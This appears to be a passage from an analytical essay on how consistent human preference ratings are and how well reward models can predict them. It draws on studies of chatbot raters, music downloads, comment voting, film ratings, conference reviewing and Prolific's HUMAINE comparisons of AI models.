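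The sample is too small to estimate these rates precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 77%, and it would be wider if it accounted for only ten people making the choices. For slight preferences, the interval runs from 41% to 74%. The difference between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, only about 1.4 times its standard error, yet the researchers relied on it when they restricted their later tests to strong preferences. The published count also doesn't separate participants who reversed their choice from those who switched to "about the same", which is a smaller inconsistency.

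Raters can be more consistent when the question is more definite. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two answers from 1 to 5, and later scored some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original. Two different raters came within one point of each other 78% of the time for overall similarity and 84% for similarity of form. This is a lenient test, since two people who picked scores at random would pass it 52% of the time. If all the disagreement between raters were random error, raters would differ from their own earlier scores about as often as from other raters' scores. They differed from their own less often, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from stable differences between raters, at least for similarity.

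Existing datasets can sometimes replace a planned retest, because the same person may have rated nearly the same thing twice. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in PRISM, where people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where 100 people score how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. Their idea comes from survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the respondent has no real opinion.

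Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts. They measured similarity with a small language model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, far above the overall 20%, perhaps because many raters had only a few similar pairs, while a minority with many pairs were more consistent.

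Some of these raters may have had good reason to give different scores, because in 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs the prompts were identical but the chatbot's answers were not. In 44 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were all the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache.

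Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs by hand, classifying 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Four pairs looked like careless mistakes, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers also report that all the inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges were non-attitudes. This follows largely from their definitions, since they classified a rating as a non-attitude rather than a constructed preference if the exchange gave no plausible basis for a preference.

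These 44 cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. If raters had scored 100 identical exchanges twice, the rate would be 44%, but if they had scored 600, it would be about 7%. The scores may also depend on what else the rater was looking at. A greeting could deserve 100 on its own but seem worth much less beside a livelier one.

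PluriHarms contains no identical repeats, so it tests sensitivity to wording with seven pairs of similar prompts. The researchers judged that the two prompts meant the same thing in three of these pairs. On those three, a rater's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to the same request in different technical terms. A rater without technical knowledge might not notice that the two are equivalent. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so different scores were often correct, yet these pairs count toward the 36%.

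The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Consistency was measured by comparing the spread of each rater's scores within each theme with a random baseline. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They concluded that inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out, because inconsistent raters tend to give more lenient ratings.

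Part of this association may come from the scale. Scores can't exceed 100, so a rater who finds most prompts very harmful has little room to vary. If her average score is 90, the standard deviation of her scores can be at most 30, but with an average of 50 it could be as high as 50. The baseline should correct for some of this, though perhaps not all. A rater who gives every prompt in a theme the same high score also does well on this measure, even if some of those prompts are nearly harmless. Filtering raters by this measure could therefore remove careful raters and keep indiscriminate ones.

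Whatever the cause, removing people who give lower scores will raise the average and flip some close verdicts. If the filter removes the less consistent half, the overall average rises by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the groups. Interpreting the 18.6% requires knowing how many verdicts flip after removing the same number of raters at random, and after removing the same number of lenient raters regardless of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model. Removing the raters with poorer agreement from the summarization data did not improve the reward model trained on it.

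### Why raters differ

*Diverging Preferences* examined disagreement in two datasets of paired answers: MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. It counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

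These were the most common apparent reasons in samples of the contested pairs, some of which had several:

| Apparent reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

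The study concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. This goes further than the evidence allows, because the researchers inferred the reasons from the answers and did not ask the same raters to judge the pairs again. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so if a rater chooses at random between a long answer and a short one, any disagreement with other raters will look like a disagreement about length. The categories are good evidence of what raters had to weigh, but a retest is needed to show whether each rater would weigh it the same way again.

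Reward models reflected little of the disagreement. A model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores gave contested pairs an average margin of 1.22, compared with 1.57 for pairs on which raters agreed. When raters had strong preferences on both sides, the margin was 1.34, which is closer to the margin for agreed pairs than to the 0.86 for pairs that most raters called a tie.

The study also tested whether small margins could identify pairs with strongly opposed preferences. For reward models that give each answer a single number, the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label did not fix this.

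Which answer raters prefer can also depend on whether they score answers individually or compare them in pairs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 people score individual answers from 1 to 7 and 13 other people compare the same answers in pairs. They combined three raters' judgements from each method for each of 500 pairs, and the two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs.

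Most of the conflicts involved ties. In 27.5% of pairs, the scores were equal but the direct comparison had a winner, and in 17.5% the scores differed but the direct comparison was a tie. The two methods had opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. When both had a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

Different people used each form, so these conflicts include ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth person's direct comparison matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, with half credit if only one side was a tie. On the same measure, the scores and the direct comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. A combined judgement should be more stable than one person's choice, so the form may still have had some effect, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of the nearly 60% inconsistency to it.

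The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo was a cleaner test because the same model gave both the scores and the comparisons, with a setting that minimizes randomness. Its scores and comparisons agreed in 42% of 42,000 pairs and gave opposite winners in about 9%. So asking for scores instead of comparisons can by itself change the verdict, at least for a machine rater.

Whether people score answers or compare them may also change which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the answers with those of a reference system, randomly chosen answers won 33.9% of the time, those selected by the score-trained model won 39.2%, and those selected by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%. When people scored the answers separately, the score-trained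 model improved on random selection by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. These differences are uncertain, because each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. If the pattern is real, random error alone can't explain it, because random error wouldn't favour the model trained on the same form of feedback used to evaluate it.

### What repeated ratings cannot detect

Even very high reliability doesn't rule out a bias that all raters share, because such a bias causes no disagreement. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people to compare four positions for an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They repeatedly split the data in half and estimated each position's popularity from each half. The two sets of estimates matched closely, with a reliability of 0.975 when the advertisement was labelled as sponsored and 0.966 when it wasn't. People could still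 disagree a great deal about individual answers. A shared bias would also appear in both halves and make them match better.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether raters' standards changed over time. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early system and summaries written by people. The share of raters who preferred one kind to the other stayed roughly constant, so the group's standards probably did not drift much. The check would not have revealed a bias present from the start, or changes in individual raters that cancelled out.

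Repeated ratings can also make a misunderstanding look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret "helpful" as "informative", "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". These raters are answering different questions, and clearer instructions might remove the disagreement. But because each may be consistent, a retest would suggest that they have stable but different preferences. To find out whether they misunderstood, a developer would have to ask raters how they understood the task or check whether groups of raters apply the criteria differently.

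Ziegler and colleagues had noticed their raters' preference for copied text only because their own preference differed. Stiennon and colleagues therefore compared their raters' judgments with their own throughout the new project. On pairs from one early system, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, with a standard error of 2 points. This comparison can expose only those rater biases that the researchers don't share. Training raters to agree with researchers may even pass on the researchers' biases, which would raise the agreement rate.

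## What ratings of songs, films and papers show about the role of content

Few people have judged the same AI answers twice, but researchers in other fields have given the same songs, films and papers to separate groups, or to the same people on separate occasions. If content alone determined approval, the results would match. How closely they match depends a great deal on whether people can see what others chose. Download counts measure popularity, and a popular song attracts listeners who make it more popular. This can't happen with private ratings, which people give without seeing anyone else's.

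### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them from one to five stars and download the ones they liked. The researchers ran the experiment twice with different visitors. Each time, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads and had the same songs and similar visitors, so the songs can't explain why the worlds diverged.

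In the first run, which showed the songs in random order, visitors to the worlds had a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity (Salganik and Watts, 2009, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*). In the second, which sorted the songs by downloads, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

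The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. Two groups of 700 people would differ somewhat even if nobody influenced anybody, so the researchers also split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves. In both runs, the worlds differed more than the halves did. Sorting the songs by popularity raised unpredictability by about 50%, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

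Downloads were also more concentrated in the worlds. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all songs have equal shares of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In the first run, it was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the worlds. In the second run, it was 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the worlds.

Content still mattered. Salganik and colleagues found that the songs most popular with the independent group rarely did badly in any world, and the least popular rarely did well. Although the results of any single world were noisy, the average over many worlds was highly repeatable. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds of the first run had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ranks across the eight worlds of the second.

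The songs' average success was repeatable only for a similar audience. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Average ranks in its two worlds correlated at only 0.52 with those in the second run. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds, but with the new audience it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Average success therefore depended on who was listening as well as on the music.

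Salganik and Watts also tested how well the independent group's downloads predicted the outcome in a single world. They measured the error by adding up the differences between predicted and actual shares over all 48 songs. In the second run, predicting an equal share for every song gave an error of 0.77, and using the independent group's shares reduced it to 0.65, an improvement of 16%. In the third run, the improvement was 38%. They concluded that some of the unpredictability would remain even with perfect knowledge of people's existing preferences.

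The 16% probably understates how much the songs' appeal mattered. The prediction used the independent group's shares unchanged, and these were much more even than the shares in any world. Their Gini coefficient was 0.19, so the prediction could have removed at most about half of the error, even if it had ranked every song correctly. The samples were also small, with about 21 downloads per song in each world of the second run. Even if every download had been an independent choice, chance alone would have produced an error of roughly 0.2.

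The influence seems to have affected which songs people played more than how much they liked them. In the second run, the average rating was 3.31 stars in the worlds and 3.22 in the independent group. Visitors downloaded 40% of the songs they played in the worlds and 38% in the independent group. These averages differ far less than the chances of listening did, though they could hide opposite effects on popular and unpopular songs.

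A rater comparing two AI answers sees no download counts and has to read both answers. The divergence between worlds is therefore weak evidence about how raters choose, and the independent group is a closer comparison. In the first run, a song's average star rating also correlated strongly (0.87) with the share of its listeners who downloaded it.

### Votes and shares

In a later version of the Music Lab, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity ranking to test whether songs falsely shown as popular would become popular. The false ranking weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can still regain the lead if enough people resist the majority, because each of their choices gives later people a reason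 to do the same.

A single false vote can change a score. *Social influence bias*, by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, reports a randomized experiment from 2013 on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers gave 4,049 new comments an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote, and left 95,290 alone, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. They chose the comments at random, so the three groups should have been equally good on average.

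MIT News reports that a false up-vote on a comment made the next person to see it 32% more likely to vote it up, and raised its final score by 25% on average, compared with untreated comments. These are relative increases, so a 32% rise would turn a 5% chance of an up-vote into 6.6%. False down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but other readers cancelled out the effect with corrective up-votes. False up-votes attracted more up-votes in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

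An early up-vote could raise the score by changing readers' opinions or by attracting readers who vote up more often anyway. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers distinguished the two by following the same users over time. The false votes led more people to vote, but the researchers found little evidence that the votes attracted a different kind of person. The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions.

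*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports a different pattern in later randomized experiments on the discussion site Reddit. An early up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11%, but the experiments found no such effect for comments. An early down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and those of comments by 37%, with no sign that readers corrected these drops. Reddit sorts posts and comments partly by votes, so a down-vote can make a comment harder to find as well as less appealing. Early votes evidently matter on both sites, but the sites differ in whether up-votes or down-votes have the larger effect, and by how much.

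These findings apply to reward models when developers use public votes as preference labels. If the first vote is due to chance, the resulting error is random and can't be predicted from the text. If early voters share a taste for jokes, herding will increase the advantage jokes get, and the reward model can learn this shared bias. Raters who work alone don't influence each other, though they may also share a taste for jokes.

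Shares are even harder to predict, because each one exposes the post to a new audience. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used data on a post's content, its author and the author's past success to predict how far it would spread on Twitter. Their best models explained less than half of the variance.

The unexplained half could come from missing data or from chance, so the researchers also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network whose properties they knew. Predictions could be much more accurate in the simulation, but only if all posts were almost equally good and the predictor knew their quality exactly. Small errors in measuring quality substantially lowered the best possible accuracy. This makes it plausible that the Twitter models were close to the best anyone could achieve, but a simulation can't prove it.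 The limit also doesn't apply to a rater's choice between two answers, because the answers don't spread from person to person.

### Films rated twice

People are also inconsistent when they privately rate the same film more than once. Designers of recommender systems, which predict what films a user will like, call the resulting limit on accuracy the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines it as the expected squared error of the best possible algorithm.

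The barrier is easy to derive for one user and one film. Suppose her ratings vary at random around an average μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and the system predicts the score c. Her deviations from μ average out to zero, so:

expected squared error = (μ − c)² + σ²

The first term is zero if the system predicts her average exactly, but the second is the same for every prediction, so the lowest possible root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is σ. For example, if she gives a film three stars half the time and four stars the other half, μ is 3.5 and σ is 0.5. A prediction of 3.5 is always wrong by half a star, so its RMSE is 0.5. A prediction of 4 is exactly right half the time but wrong by a full star the other half, so its RMSE is 0.71.

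Researchers can't observe μ, but they can estimate σ by asking for each rating twice. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the ratings has a variance of 2σ² and a root-mean-square size of √2 × σ. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) reports RMSE values from 0.557 to 0.8156 for the inconsistency of users' film ratings. If these values are differences between two ratings of the same film by the same user, σ is between 0.39 and 0.58 stars. The barrier is σ rather than the difference itself, because the difference contains the errors of two ratings and the system has to predict only one.

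Across many users and films, the barrier is the average of σ² over all the ratings the system has to predict. *Users and Noise* (Said, Jain and colleagues, 2012) estimated it for a commercial film recommender to find out whether better algorithms could still improve its predictions. Such estimates can be too low if users remember their first rating of a film and repeat it, and too high if their taste really changes before they rate it again.

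The barrier is higher for a system that predicts the same score for everyone, as an ordinary reward model does. Suppose each user rates a film several times. If the users' averages have a standard deviation of 1 star, and each user's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single shared prediction can't achieve an RMSE below √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12 stars.

The barrier also applies to ratings of AI answers because it depends only on one person's inconsistency in her own judgements. The same random error affects choices between two items. If a user's ratings of each film are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, she will give the better film the higher rating 92% of the time when their averages are one star apart, but only 76% of the time when they are half a star apart. These film figures may not apply to AI answers. Someone who rates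 a film from memory may be less consistent than a rater with both answers on the screen, but developers often ask about answers that are closer in quality than two random films.

### Papers before two committees

Scientific reviewing also resembles the rating of answers in that experts judge a text before it has had much chance to become popular. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

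The two committees agreed on 74% of the papers, mostly on rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.33. By the formula for choices between two options, the 74% agreement rate means that the best possible predictor of one committee's decisions would be right between 74% and 85% of the time. A program that rejected every paper would be right about 74% of the time.

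The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and each again rejected about half of what the other accepted. Decisions were about as consistent as before, although the conference had grown several times larger.

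Neither experiment can separate random error from stable differences between reviewers, because no reviewer judged the same paper twice. Reviewers on one committee could also influence each other in discussion, so a decision is not simply an average of private ratings. Committees also have to set an acceptance cutoff among many papers of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely than it would be for a random pair of papers.

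Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half of the variation in individual reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. They also found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but some correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying the best ones. Citations are an imperfect test of this because researchers find papers through other papers that cite them, so citation counts partly measure popularity. Accepted papers also vary less in quality than submitted papers do, which by itself lowers the correlation.

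## How well models predict which answer a person will choose

People change their own ratings of films, and two committees judging the same papers accept different ones, so even a good program will make mistakes when it predicts such judgements from content alone. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (June 2026) reports on a study in which members of the public compare AI models. In about 66% of cases, programs could predict from a conversation which model a participant would choose. Nothing the researchers tried raised that figure by more than about one percentage point.

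### From conversation to vote

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), participants from the UK and US chatted with two unnamed models side by side on any topic they chose. They wrote at least three messages, each of which went to both models. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, and picked an overall winner. They could also call a tie, and did so in 65% of the comparisons on trust but only 10% of the overall ones.

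By June 2026 the study had 50,769 decisive votes (those with an overall winner) covering 51 models, and 23,707 people had taken part. To predict these votes, Prolific used the length and structure of each conversation, how much each model hedged and flattered the user, and quality scores from a language model. One predictor estimated the winner directly from these features, while another first predicted the four separate judgements and then combined them.

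Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Tuning the predictors, recalibrating their probabilities and leaving out the noisiest of the four judgements changed it by at most half a percentage point. Predictors using sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as lists of numbers, reached only about 59%, because embeddings capture a conversation's topic better than its quality. Accuracy was the same for raters whose votes were not in the training data, so it did not depend on memorizing individual raters.

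Most of the difficulty in predicting choices came from close pairs. In pairs with a clear winner, the measured gap in quality was more than twice as large, and the choice was easy to predict.

### Attempts to do better

A list of features can miss something a reader would notice, so Prolific asked a language model to read both answers and predict the winner. In another version, the model also saw the rater's reasons for her earlier choices. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point. The researchers then tried models that assume there are several hidden types of rater, each with its own preferences, and estimate those types from the votes. These models did not improve the predictions.

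To find new features, the researchers also gave a language model pairs of answers with the rater's choice and had it explain why the winner had won. They turned the explanations into features, such as whether an answer commits to a recommendation or names its sources, and had the answers scored on them without revealing the winner. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points with these blind scores. The explanations had sounded convincing, but it is easy to find something good about an answer already labeled the winner.

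Better methods may exist, since none of the methods Prolific describes trains a whole language model on the votes, as developers do when they build a reward model. The tests of personal history also had little data, with about two decisive votes per person and only 2,386 raters who had made five or more comparisons. A rater's reasons for preferring one answer about a recipe may not help predict her choice between two answers about tax, even if her tastes never change.

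### Whether 66% is a ceiling

A predictor has reached 66% accuracy, so the ceiling is at least that high. Prolific argues that the ceiling is close to 66%, using factor analysis, a method of looking for common causes behind correlated ratings. A single factor accounts for 65% of the variance in participants' five ratings, which suggests that each participant forms one general impression that influences their ratings. Prolific treats the 65% as a natural ceiling on accuracy and says its closeness to 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

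The two percentages measure different things, so their match proves nothing. The 65% measures how closely the five ratings agree with one another, and it is calculated without using the conversation. If participants tossed a coin to choose a winner and then favoured that model in all five ratings, one factor would account for 100% of the variance, but no predictor could exceed 50% accuracy.

The two scales also start from different points, since guessing gives an accuracy of 50% but explains none of the variance. A factor that accounts for 65% of the variance in a rating has a correlation of √0.65, or 0.81, with that rating. If both follow a normal distribution, they favour the same model with this probability:

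1/2 + arcsin(0.81) / π ≈ 0.80

So a predictor that recovered the general impression perfectly would be right about 80% of the time, not 65%.

Prolific acknowledges that without a retest it can't tell how much of the remaining 34% is random error and how much is information that its predictors don't capture. It plans to run a retest, but no results seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

The ceiling formula implies that participants should repeat at least 55% of their choices, since predictors already get 66% right. If they repeat 60%, the ceiling is at most 72%, and current predictors have little room to improve. If they repeat 90%, the ceiling for a predictor given their tastes is at least 90%, far above current accuracy. Even then, the retest couldn't show whether the missing information is in the answers or in the rater, because each HUMAINE conversation has only one judge, the person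 who wrote the messages.

The pairs are probably harder than average. As Petrova and colleagues explain, an algorithm chooses the two models to make the outcome as uncertain as possible, so the rankings converge faster. In the Bradley-Terry model, a ceiling of 66% corresponds to a reward margin of about 0.66 in every pair. With the same raters but margins twice as large, the ceiling would be 79%.

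Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells human judgements, and developers would need fewer of them if programs could predict them. Its sales page *For gaps that automation can't fix* offers to test whether a model's output is "good, or just liked", a distinction the HUMAINE report also argues for. The report is not peer reviewed, although *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Prolific withholds the conversations because developers could train on them, so outsiders can't try to beat the 66%.

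### What the rater's background adds

According to Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge. The evidence for this is mostly about how raters fill in the form. For example, demographic group predicts about 1% of the variation in how much they write in optional comments. It is also almost unrelated to how their separate judgements fit together, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

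These patterns of judgement persist within a person. In about 42% of decisive votes, at least three of the four separate judgements favoured the overall winner and none favoured the loser. In 41%, one or two favoured the winner and the rest were ties, and in 17% at least one favoured the loser. Raters repeated their earlier pattern 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. Their history also helped to predict whether they would name a winner, raising the AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. Raters therefore differ consistently in how readily they choose, but the 66% figure doesn't reflect this because it covers only votes with a winner.

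The main evidence against demographics having a large effect on which answer a person chooses is that adding a rater's profile did not improve prediction. But Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 between political groups and 1.3 between ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

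Both findings can be true because neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking each win about half the votes when compared with each other. If 52% of one group prefer a model and 50% of another do, knowing a rater's group barely helps to predict her vote, but over thousands of votes the difference can move the model several places.

### Substance, flattery and length

Prolific also used 49,383 votes to estimate how features of the conversation affect a model's chance of winning. Each odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of winning are multiplied when a model's advantage on a feature grows by one standard deviation. The table adds the resulting chance of winning in an otherwise even pair. For example, an odds ratio of 1.28 gives a chance of 1.28 / 2.28, or 56%.

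| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Chance of winning | Odds ratio within models | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 57% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 48% | 0.96 | 49% |

The pooled figures mix differences between answers with differences between models. If a model wins often for other reasons, the features of its answers will also be associated with winning. The within-model figures control for each model's general strength.

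Achieving the user's goal, which Prolific calls substance, has the largest effect in the table, but the effect is modest. Always picking the answer with the higher substance score would predict the person's choice in only about 58% of pairs, if the scores follow a normal distribution. Answers were also more likely to be chosen if they were more engaging (odds ratio 1.31 within models) or more relevant to the user's own situation (1.21). Answers whose confidence better matched the evidence were slightly less likely to be chosen (0.91).

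Flattery's effect shrinks by about 60% (in log odds) after the control, which implies that flattering models tended to win. Prolific instead attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But weak models lose more often, so if they were the ones that flattered, pooling would make flattery look less rewarding than it is. If flattery is part of the reason people preferred the winning models, the control removes some of its real effect, and the estimate of 1.12 is too low.

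Prolific concludes that the public rewards substance over surface by about 2.5 to 1. The ratio compares wins by the more effective answer that did not rely on length or flattery with wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. Prolific estimates that surface appeal decided between 6.6% and 9% of contests, so the two groups together probably cover only about a quarter of the votes. A language model scored the features, and all these figures would be affected if it tended to score warmth as flattery or fluency as substance.

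### Accuracy on other test sets

Reward models trained on other human labels reach similar accuracy. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* gives results for an early open-source reward model, based on a language model called DeBERTa, on four kinds of pairs:

| Pairs of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions, written with web search | 61.6% |
| Summaries, from Stiennon and colleagues' project | 71.5% |
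| Anthropic's helpful-harmless conversations | 69.3% |
| Synthetic pairs | 99.9% |

Newer systems also struggle when the judgement is a matter of taste. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025) combined 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. Most language models barely did better than chance, while a reward model trained to judge writing reached 74% accuracy.

The 99.9% in the table comes from the same reward model as the 61.6%. OpenAssistant suspects that a surface pattern in the synthetic pairs reveals the better answer. Scores above 90% on benchmarks with clear or verified answers can have a sounder basis than a surface pattern. Neither result contradicts a limit of about two in three for predicting everyday votes.

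One difference is that a benchmark designer can choose pairs in which only one answer is correct and leave out the close ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, a ceiling of 90% requires a margin of 2.2, more than three times the margin for 66%.

The labels differ as well, because on everyday votes a reward model also loses points when the rater slips. Suppose a reward model finds the better answer in 90% of pairs and a rater does so in 70%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree this often:

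0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The same reward model would therefore score 90% against verified answers and 66% against single votes.

People may also want something other than correctness. In HUMAINE, the language-model judge gave top marks for helpfulness and completeness to AI models that reason at length before answering, but these models finished in the bottom half of the ranking by votes. Prolific found that users considered them careful and clinical. A reward model that recognizes correct answers very well could predict these votes badly.

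### A claim of 0.84 AUC

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) tested ten language models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, first with the text alone and again with four added features: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar it is to the prompt. With these features, the best model's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.84 and its accuracy on pairs rose from 72% to 83%.

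It's unclear what this AUC measures. AUC requires negative cases, but in this dataset the chosen answer beats the rejected one in every pair, so researchers have to create the negatives. They could reverse the order of some pairs, or score answers individually and treat the rejected ones as negatives. The second method would compare answers to different prompts, whereas the training loss only compares answers to the same prompt. Oprea and Bâra describe the task as binary classification without defining the negatives, so their 0.84 can't be compared with AUC figures from other studies.

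The data split is also unclear. Oprea and Bâra list the dataset's official division into 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs, but their algorithm loads the data and then splits it. Their best model, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, had already trained on helpful-harmless data. If they made a new split, the model could already have trained on some of the test pairs.

The features give little reason to expect such a gain. Chosen texts averaged 956 characters and rejected texts 940, and both were almost equally similar to the prompt. The refusal indicator flagged 72–73% of both, which is probably too many for it to be detecting refusals reliably. Oprea and Bâra argue that weak features can become useful in combination. That is possible, especially since overall averages can hide differences within pairs, but a program calculates these features from text the language model already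 reads.

Accuracy of 83% would also require two raters to agree on at least 72% of pairs. If two raters agreed only as often as Anthropic's researchers and raters did, about 63% of the time, accuracy could be at most 75%. The raters may have agreed more with one another than with the researchers, so 83% isn't impossible. But until someone reproduces it on the official test set, the 69% that OpenAssistant reports for the same reward model is the safer figure.

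### Predicting a rating from the rater's own words

A predictor might do better if raters explained their ratings. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) tested this with nearly 10,000 baseball fans who had rated a day at the ballpark from 0 to 10. The survey then showed fans their rating and asked them to explain it. The language model GPT-4.1 predicted each rating from the explanation alone. It was exactly right 36% of the time and within one point 67% of the time.

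The 67% is less impressive than it sounds, because most fans gave high ratings. The follow-up study, *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026), reports that 6,497 of 9,999 fans chose 8, 9 or 10. A program that ignored the text and always guessed 9 would therefore be within one point 65% of the time.

Other measures show that the model did learn a lot from the text. Its average error was 1.29 points, compared with 1.91 for the best constant guess, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the fans' ratings. By the attenuation formula, a correlation that high requires the ratings to have a reliability of at least 0.67, assuming their random error is unrelated to the text. But a fan who gives a 7 on a day when she might as easily have given an 8 will then explain a 7, so her text may reflect some of that error. The correlation with ratings from another day could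 be lower.

When the model was wrong, its predictions were usually too low, by about one point on average. One fan wrote that everything was great except for the $40 parking, and the model predicted a 5, but she had given a 10. Hong and colleagues attribute such cases to people explaining a rating by mentioning whatever stood out, often a complaint, while the rating itself also reflects a pleasant afternoon and years of loyalty to the team.

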